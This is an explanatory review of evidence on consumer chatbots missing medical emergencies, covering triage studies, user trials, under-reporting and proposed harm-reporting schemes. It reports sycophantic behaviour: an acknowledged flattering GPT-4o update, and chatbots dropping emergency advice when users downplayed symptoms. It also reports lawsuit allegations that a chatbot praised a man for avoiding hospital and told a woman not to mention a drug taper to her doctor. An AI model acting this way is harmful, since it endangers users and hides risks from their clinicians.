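# Detecting rare harms from consumer chatbots that give health guidance

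## What is a missed emergency, and how often do tests find one?

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large collections of text and can write an answer to almost any question. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, including questions about insurance and lab results as well as symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

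In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which volunteers acted out medical scenarios with a chatbot. Two volunteers sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

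That second conversation is a missed emergency because the user describes a condition needing immediate care and the chatbot does not direct them to it. The term covers only the faulty advice, not what the user does next or whether they are injured. A relative may call an ambulance anyway, and a user who gets perfect advice may ignore it. Some patients are unhurt by a delay, and others would have died even if they had gone to hospital at once. Harm means the injury or death that results from the advice. The term "adverse event" is broader and covers any bad health outcome after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

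Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. A chatbot under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the condition needs, and over-triages when it recommends more. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. For a chatbot detecting emergencies, sensitivity is the share of emergencies that it sends to emergency care, and the under-triage rate is the share that it does not. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, so both figures are needed to judge its performance. The same measures apply to software that searches stored conversations for missed emergencies.

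### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health guidance, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Nature Medicine published their results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

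The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. The team ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or short written cases, under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions were all the combinations of four two-way variables: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as lack of transport, and whether the patient passed on someone's mistaken view of the symptoms, usually that they were nothing serious. The prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four urgency levels, explain its choice, and give a confidence score.

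Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Half the vignettes had a single correct level. In the other half, the "edge cases", two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. The best-known results come from the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Responses at the correct level |
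|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

At level A, the least urgent, the chatbot's only possible error was over-triage. When it made that error, it mostly advised a scheduled visit, one step up, and it never sent the patient to an emergency department. At level D, the most urgent, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses, the 52% cited in news reports. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

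The 64 responses cover only two clinical scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old man with asthma is still wheezing after four doses of his rescue inhaler. In the other, a young man with type 1 diabetes has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The other five occurred when the ketoacidosis case included laboratory results. When that case gave only symptoms, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. In explaining its answers to the asthma case, the chatbot identified the man's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

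During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 responses. Combining these responses with the original 64 would give 33 failures in 192, or 17%, so the choice of cases alone can change the headline rate by a factor of three. The team thinks the chatbot recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is only two scenarios of one kind and four of the other.

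Remarks from friends and relatives had an effect only in the edge cases, where the share of responses that moved to a different urgency level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a meaningful difference between Black and white patients.

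The researchers also recorded when ChatGPT displayed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They collected 224 responses to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. For another patient, who had no method in mind, it appeared in 23 of 32 responses. A user could not predict from these results when the banner will appear. A response without the banner is not necessarily a missed emergency, because the written answer may still urge prompt care.

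### The dispute over the 52% figure

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which the user answers follow-up questions, not for a single verdict on a single prompt.

The journal's reviewers had raised much of this before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, one pointed out that nobody had checked the vignettes against the way consumers write, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. Another found the prompts unlike anything a patient would type and asked for open-ended answers. This reviewer was also uneasy that the main claim rested on four vignettes, and after the revision still held that the model seemed to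 handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The same reviewer doubted that the study amounted to 960 tests, because most of the variations barely changed the output.

If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. But they came from 16 near-copies of each of four cases, so the 52% is a far less certain estimate for emergencies in general than that interval suggests.

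Ramaswamy and colleagues replied by reframing the work as a stress test. They listed the forced choice among its limitations and added the textbook emergencies and most of the suicide vignettes. They kept the standardised wording because free-form messages would have made it impossible to isolate the effect of race or of a friend's reassurance. They considered it fair to test emergencies because HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark of health conversations, includes emergency referrals, and ChatGPT Health does not screen out urgent questions. They also argued that tidy vignettes probably make the chatbot look better than it would in real use, since real users leave things out. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and they conceded that the size and even the direction of the difference would need direct evaluation.

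In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses, all of them on the asthma case without test results. When the team rewrote the vignettes as a patient might put them and let the models answer in prose, under-triage rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

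The prose answers explain most of the gap. Every answer counted as a failure told the patient to be seen the same day, which falls between levels C and D, and many also said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading came back high. Two language models acting as judges had to convert that advice into a letter, and they were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. The format had the opposite effect in a different asthma case that the team wrote itself. Three of five models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they answered freely.

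The physician who audited the retest's answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 failures at Mount Sinai were not missed emergencies. A single auditor does not outweigh three physicians working from guidelines, but the 52% depends on one contestable label. The retest also does not show that ChatGPT Health avoids these failures, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to the product in Australia and instead tested the underlying kind of model through programming interfaces.

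### Tests of other models

Tests with more emergencies have found lower rates for leading models, though not uniformly. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Across all the vignettes, 763 of the 786 mistakes were over-triage. The conditions were favourable to the chatbots, because their instructions identified the task as psychiatric triage and the typical message was 564 words long and contained every relevant fact.

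CARE-Bench comes closer to ordinary use, because it reveals a case in stages and lets the model answer in its own words. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 51 messages that called for same-day or emergency care. Without special instructions, the models missed between 5.9% (the best two) and 86.3% (the worst, an open medical model). GPT-5.5 missed 15.7% without instructions and 9.8% after a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. But the share of messages in which it recommended seeing a professional when the right step was self-care or a further question also rose, from 43.1% to 56.9%. The most common failing across the 11 models was not asking the user for more information when that was the right step. In those cases they asked 19% of the time without instructions and 33.5% with them. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee did the human review of these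 cases, so the labels have less clinical authority than Mount Sinai's.

These results partly support OpenAI's argument that a real conversation would repair a poor first answer, since a model that asks the right question can correct itself. But more turns can also undo a good answer. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play patients in conversations of up to ten turns with three WhatsApp health chatbots deployed in India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots identified emergencies correctly at first, then withdrew their advice when the simulated patient played the symptoms down without adding any new fact. One agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the simulated patient said that babies sleep a lot. A test that scored only the first answer would have counted such a conversation as a success.

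### What happens when people use the advice

All of these tests score the chatbot's words, and the trial by Bean and colleagues also measured what people decided. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

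Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

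In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. In others, the chatbot mentioned the right condition but the user did not take up the suggestion. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the human participants. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted the real patients' results, which is a reason for caution about simulations such as SIM-UT.

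According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI said that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. The models are two years old, but a better model does not by itself make users tell it more or follow its advice more closely. Only a new trial with people could show how far the gap has narrowed. The volunteers were also neither ill nor frightened, which may have made them either more careful or less careful than real patients.

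OpenAI has published its own comparison of physicians with several models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, which it made available to free users in May 2026. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second panel of physicians compared these with the models' answers, assessing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it missed warning signs and needed referrals less often. This is the most favourable evidence on a widely used model, and unlike the vignette studies, it uses realistic conversations. However, the developer ran the study itself, and a representative sample contains few rare events. If one conversation in a hundred were an emergency, the 3,500 responses would include about 35 answers to emergencies, divided among the models and the physicians.

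### Why a test result is not a rate of harm

For any one condition, the number of people whom missed emergencies injure in a week is a product of five quantities:

injuries = N × p × m × d × h

N is the number of people who ask about their health, p is the share of them who describe a given condition, and m is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot misses it. Among the affected users, d is the share who delay care they would otherwise have sought, and h is the share of those delays that cause injury. The total is the sum over all conditions. A vignette test estimates m for the conditions and wording in the test.

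N is the denominator, the number of people or conversations exposed, and a rate of harm can't be calculated without it. It is easy to get wrong. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* put daily use of ChatGPT Health at about 40 million people. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) had reported the same number two days before ChatGPT Health existed, so it describes ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI told Medical Economics that the health feature was open only to a limited number of users.

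The share p is harder to estimate, and it matters at least as much as anything the tests measure. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users describes an emergency, or 23,000 people. A miss rate of 5.5% would leave about 1,270 of them without the right advice, and a rate of 52% would leave about 12,000. If the share were one in 1,000, both results would be ten times larger. These shares are invented for illustration. The vignette studies can't be used to estimate the real share, because researchers choose how many cases of asthma or stroke to include.

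The wording of a question changes m itself. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* from common search queries such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", which are far shorter than a 564-word case history. Physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot, but the chatbots dated from 2024 and most of the questions described no emergency.

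The remaining terms, d and h, depend on what people do after they close the conversation. Evidence about them can come only from use after release, through passive or active surveillance. In passive surveillance, a developer or regulator waits for users, clinicians or companies to report harm. In active surveillance, investigators search conversation logs or medical records without waiting for a report. The Mount Sinai team had no data from either. When the editors of Nature Medicine asked for data on the actual use of ChatGPT Health, the team replied that none were available.

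## Why do so few harmed users report, and what has surfaced so far?

Passive surveillance works only if somebody reports a harm. In the UK and many other countries, the law requires reports of harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter found no comparable requirement for chatbots. He also noted that most people have never heard of the websites that collect reports of such incidents. Users can complain to the developer, but developers treat that feedback as commercially sensitive and do not share it.

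### The steps from harm to report

A harmed user's report reaches a developer, regulator or database only if the user survives and is able to report, suspects that the chatbot played a part, knows where to send a report, and takes the trouble to send it. The share of harmed users who report is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities below are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

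| Step | Hypothetical probability | Users remaining out of 1,000 harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Survives and is able to report | 0.9 | 900 |
| Suspects the chatbot | 0.2 | 180 |
| Knows where to report | 0.1 | 18 |
| Takes the trouble | 0.2 | 3.6 |

So 1,000 injuries produce about four reports. Anyone who receives those four reports cannot infer that there were 1,000 injuries, because other combinations of injury counts and probabilities also produce four reports. If only 2% of survivors suspected the chatbot instead of 20%, four reports would correspond to about 10,000 injuries. A smaller problem could easily go unnoticed, since with 100 harmed users and the probabilities in the table, there is about a 70% chance that nobody reports.

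Publicity would help only to a limited extent. If every user knew where to report, the 1,000 injuries would produce 36 reports. If everyone who suspected the chatbot also filed a report, there would be 180. The other 720 survivors would still not report, because they never connected their injury with the chatbot. A relative or clinician can report on a user's behalf, but only if they know about the conversation.

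Missed emergencies are probably less likely than drug reactions to get through each of these steps. A drug reaction often causes a new symptom, such as a rash days after the first pill, and the leaflet in the box may list it. In a missed emergency, the user already had the blood clot or infection when they opened the chatbot, so the injury looks like the natural course of the illness. To suspect the chatbot, the user has to realise that earlier treatment would have helped, which even doctors often find hard to judge. Users who had hoped their symptoms were minor may also remember the decision to wait as their own.

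Harmed users are also less likely to survive, because many conditions in which a delay of hours matters can kill people or, like stroke, leave them unable to speak. Clinicians also have less information. A prescription appears in the patient's records, but a chatbot conversation appears only if the patient mentions it and somebody writes it down.

Researchers have only recently begun to study how often patients tell clinicians about using chatbots, but they have studied disclosure of complementary medicine for longer. *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers* (Foley, Steel and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies and estimated that about a third of people who took herbal medicines, supplements or similar products told their medical provider. Patients often didn't tell because the provider never asked or because they feared disapproval. Both reasons could apply to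 chatbots, but the proportion who disclose may differ, because asking a question feels less like a treatment than taking a supplement does.

### Under-reporting in medicine

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported, even where reporting schemes are well established. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions people reported with those researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was lower for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, but still 85%.

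Hospital reporting systems also miss most harm. For *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues reviewed the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. Reviewers searched each chart for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and read further when they found one. They identified 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reports had captured four. The inspector general of the US health department found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events in a sample of older and disabled patients, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. The two studies defined harmful events differently, which may explain some of the difference between their reporting rates.

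If chatbot users reported at the 6% rate implied by Hazell and Shakir's median, 1,000 injuries would produce 60 reports. The actual number would probably be lower, because the reporters in those studies were mostly health professionals who could see from the record which drug the patient had taken and had an official scheme to report to. The hospital comparisons also depended on a chart that recorded both the treatment and the injury. A reviewer reading the chart of a patient with a burst appendix will learn that the patient arrived late, but usually not that a chatbot had advised waiting.

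### Accounts collected by a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) screened 237 responses and analysed the 185 that were usable. Affected people wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts described delusional beliefs and that the chatbot had validated those beliefs in 50 of them. Social isolation, broken relationships, job loss and hospital admission were common outcomes.

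Four accounts described a death by suicide, all necessarily second-hand. Loss of insight, where a person no longer recognises that they are ill, was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. This fits the second step of the chain, since someone who does not recognise their illness is unlikely to blame a chatbot for it. But Morrin and colleagues point out that the difference may also arise because relatives report the more severe or conspicuous cases.

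In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. The overlap is a signal, meaning it justifies investigation but does not prove that the update caused the harm. The timing could also reflect growing chatbot use and the use of a form that opened in August 2025, which would naturally attract people with recent experiences.

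People chose whether to submit these accounts, and nobody verified them, so the collection cannot give a rate of harm. It is also poorly suited to finding missed emergencies. The version of the form for relatives has a question about whether the person thought the AI was conscious, and its list of harms includes psychosis, divorce and loss of child custody. A widow whose husband died of a heart attack after a chatbot advised him to wait could tick "Deaths", but the form has no question about delayed treatment.

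### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both gather incidents largely from the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write that such databases capture only a fraction of all AI harms and are biased towards acute, dramatic events reported in English. A person who dies of sepsis at home after a short exchange with a chatbot is unlikely to make the news unless someone finds the exchange and contacts a journalist.

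A rising count of incidents could mean that journalists are paying more attention, that more people are using chatbots, or that each use has become more dangerous. Counts are also hard to interpret because one database entry can cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

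Six of the 12 entries described individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the 2025 total must come from the remaining three, which were composites. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Harm may well have increased between the two years, but the total rose from two to more than 10,000 mainly because the 2025 figure includes aggregate estimates as well as individual cases.

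The databases can also record harm where no one has identified an injured person. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* covers studies that found problems in about half of chatbots' answers to health questions. An AI-generated explanation classifies the matter as an incident, and the entry lists the type of harm as physical injury but names no one who was hurt. Anyone using the monitor to count injuries would have to exclude entries like this one, which report only faulty answers.

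### Case reports

Doctors sometimes publish case reports on single patients in medical journals. Reiter considers these reports probably more accurate than entries on the public websites, and a clinician has at least examined the patient. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who relied on the chatbot's mistaken assessment of his symptoms and put off seeking care. He was having a transient ischaemic attack, an emergency in which blood flow to the brain is temporarily blocked, and which can precede a full stroke.

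A better-known report concerns a different kind of harmful advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, the answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but does not show what the chatbot had told him.

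Case reports favour unusual diagnoses, talkative patients and doctors with time to write. Bromide poisoning is rare enough today to be worth publishing for its own sake, but a heart attack patient's reaching hospital six hours late is not, even if a chatbot caused the delay. Reiter would like health providers to look for harm in their own records as well, as a Danish team has done with psychiatric notes.

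### Lawsuits

Lawsuits have produced the most detailed accounts, although these are allegations until a court tests them. Many of the early suits concerned mental health. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven cases in California over GPT-4o, on behalf of people who had survived delusional disorders and the families of people who had died by suicide.

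Suits over medical and drug advice followed in 2026. In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI, alleging that on the day he overdosed, ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). In October, a man in Washington state sued over advice on choosing and dosing medication, which he says preceded his hospitalisation for mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

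The clearest allegation of a missed emergency is in the suit of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida. In June 2025 he began having dizzy spells so severe that he soon spent most of his time in a recliner. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure. It also alleges that GPT-4o drew up a recovery plan that kept him in the chair and praised him for not going to hospital when church members urged him to.

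In July, he told the chatbot about odd twinges and tenderness in his groin, and asked whether he should go to hospital. It allegedly replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. Hours later he called 911, and doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs.

Groin tenderness in someone who has barely moved for weeks can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein and needs same-day assessment. If the complaint describes the exchange fairly, the chatbot missed an emergency. It is less clear how much harm the advice caused. The doctors attributed the clots to immobility, and the complaint blames the chatbot for that too. But emergency medical staff had examined Winters after a dizzy spell on 8 June and told him that he appeared stable. His doctors later thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms, so the clotting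 may have begun before his weeks in the recliner.

Winters got further along the reporting chain than most users would, because he survived and told his doctors that ChatGPT had been his main source of medical answers. One of them still wrote only that he had "self-diagnosed from the internet". A search of medical records for "ChatGPT" would miss that note but find those of his occupational therapists, who named the product.

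The suit reached court in July 2026, a year after the embolism and five months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* called the case reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, though the Nelson family had sued over drug advice two months earlier.

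The suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, is mainly about medication. Wan had epilepsy and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech, and she had job interviews to prepare for because Amazon was eliminating her role. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises her parents' allegations that GPT-4o began guiding her in January 2026 through a plan that cut the dose to zero over about 25 days, and that it advised her before a doctor's appointment not to mention the plan.

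She died around 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her blood lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range.

The central issue may be reducing the dose at all, rather than the speed of the reduction. The drug's US label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer. Her neurologist said that, given her medical history, he would not even have considered a reduction, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026).

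That report also describes an exchange that resembles a missed emergency. In early February, Wan went silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, possibly because of a seizure. The next day she asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, whether she was all right, and it told her not to worry too much about her health. A possible seizure while stopping an epilepsy drug calls for urgent medical advice, but a clinician would need to read the whole conversation to judge whether she needed emergency care by the time she asked. An OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

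Without the chat history, little would have pointed to the chatbot. Wan could not report anything herself, and if the allegations are right, her doctor did not know that she was stopping the drug. Sudden death is a known risk of epilepsy, and a low drug level looks the same whether a patient forgot her pills or followed a plan to stop taking them. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) recounts an earlier exchange about a different drug, in which Wan asked whether she could cut her pills without telling the doctor and the chatbot said that she could. Such advice can cause harm and hide it from the clinician who might have reported it.

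Lawyers are more likely to take on a case with a severe injury, a plaintiff willing to go public and a chat history that ties the advice to the outcome. Winters exchanged several hundred messages with ChatGPT about his health, and Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week on all subjects. Many missed emergencies would leave far less evidence. If a real patient died after following the dark-room advice from the trial by Bean and colleagues, the evidence would be a brief exchange on a locked phone and a death certificate listing haemorrhage as the cause.

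## How could a reporting system for chatbot harm be designed?

Regulators already run reporting systems for drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and proposals for chatbots borrow from them.

### How the existing schemes work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report after learning of the event. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, it has only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing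 homes have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. The FDA reviews every report, and manufacturers must check whether each complaint they receive is reportable.

US clinicians and consumers also report drug reactions voluntarily, either to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward the reports it receives, the most urgent within 15 days. FDA staff search the database regularly and investigate any signal they find. De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* explains that the reports are often poor. Many are duplicates, some lack necessary information, and some date the reaction to before the patient started the drug. Al-Faruque's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (2026) reported that the FDA launched a single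 platform on 11 March 2026 to replace its separate databases. The platform publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has the broadest criteria for reporting. Anyone can report any health problem that follows a vaccination, even if they doubt the vaccine caused it, and the law requires clinicians and manufacturers to report certain events. The FDA runs VAERS with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* says staff try to get more information from clinicians about serious reports, such as death, hospitalisation or permanent disability. If the reports suggest a safety problem, scientists may check for it in other data, including the medical records of large health systems.

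The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts voluntary reports from health professionals and the public. Doctors, pharmacists and scientists assess each report alongside other evidence, such as clinical trials and the MHRA's exchanges with foreign regulators. The MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists software, apps and artificial intelligence among the medical devices the scheme covers. But its *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems* says software is likely to be a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can deny that intention, so it is unclear whether the scheme covers an emergency the chatbot missed.

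None of these schemes can give a rate of harm or prove what caused an injury. The number of people exposed is usually unknown, although the CDC had reliable counts of COVID-19 vaccine doses during the pandemic. An injury may also follow exposure by coincidence. According to the guide to VAERS data, American babies receive many vaccines at the age when they are most at risk of seizures and sudden infant death, so some will fall ill soon after a vaccination by chance. Coincidence would be even harder to rule out for chatbots, because many people already have symptoms when they consult one.

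### Choices for a chatbot scheme

A reporting scheme for chatbots would first have to specify who must report. The developer has the conversation but seldom learns the outcome, the hospital sees only the outcome, and the user may be the only person who knows both. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with delusions linked to chatbots, where clinicians see the patients, developers have the logs, and regulators have legal powers but no signal to act on. With medical devices, companies must report only once they become aware of an injury. A similar duty on chatbot developers alone would produce few reports, because a developer that never asked what happened to its users would have little to report.

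Applying the FDA's complaint rules for medical devices to chatbots could be a partial remedy. The FDA treats as a complaint any written, electronic or oral communication alleging that a device is unsafe or performs badly, and the manufacturer has to evaluate it. Under these rules, if a user came home from hospital and typed "you told me to wait and I nearly died", the chatbot's developer would have to evaluate that message as a complaint, even though it was addressed to the chatbot. Users should be free to report but not required to, since it would be wrong to penalise an injured person for staying silent. Requiring clinicians to report would make sense only if they also asked patients about chatbots, because they can't report a conversation they don't know about.

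The definition of a reportable event matters just as much. A chatbot scheme modelled on VAERS would accept any health problem that followed a conversation. If one in 200 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users went to hospital within a week for any reason, there would be 1.15 million reportable events a week. In less than six weeks, the total would pass the roughly six million reports the FDA had been processing each year for all the products it regulates.

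A more practical trigger would require both a serious outcome, such as death, hospital admission or lasting disability, and advice that was less urgent than the condition needed. As with medical devices, the reporter would only need to believe that the advice may have contributed. Reviewers would still have to guard against hindsight, because a symptom that sounded trivial at the time can look like an obvious warning once they know the patient had a stroke. They could judge the advice from the conversation before reading the outcome.

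Near misses, in which a chatbot misses an emergency but nobody is injured, are worth counting because they are more common than injuries and reveal the same fault. They correspond to the device malfunctions that manufacturers must report. The MHRA has taken this approach with AI tools used in clinical practice. It has asked family doctors to report inaccuracies as well as adverse incidents, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

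But at the 5.5% miss rate in the earlier illustration, ChatGPT's developer would have about 1,270 missed emergencies to report each week, whether or not anyone was injured. The FDA allows some device manufacturers to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions, and chatbot developers could do the same for near misses while reporting deaths and serious injuries individually. The database would need to keep the two categories separate so that nobody mistook the number of bad answers for the number of people injured.

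There is a case for giving chatbot developers less than the 30 days that device manufacturers get to report harm, because a faulty update can reach every user of a chatbot within hours. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, describe an imaginary mental-health chatbot for young people. After a critical event, its developer would suspend the faulty feature within 24 hours where technically feasible and notify the regulator within 72 hours where the rules require it. An independent board would then investigate the cause. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit missed emergencies too, since establishing what happened to a patient can take weeks. However, a deadline that starts when the developer learns of a harm does not shorten the delay before then. Scott Winters's suit over his embolism reached court a year after the event.

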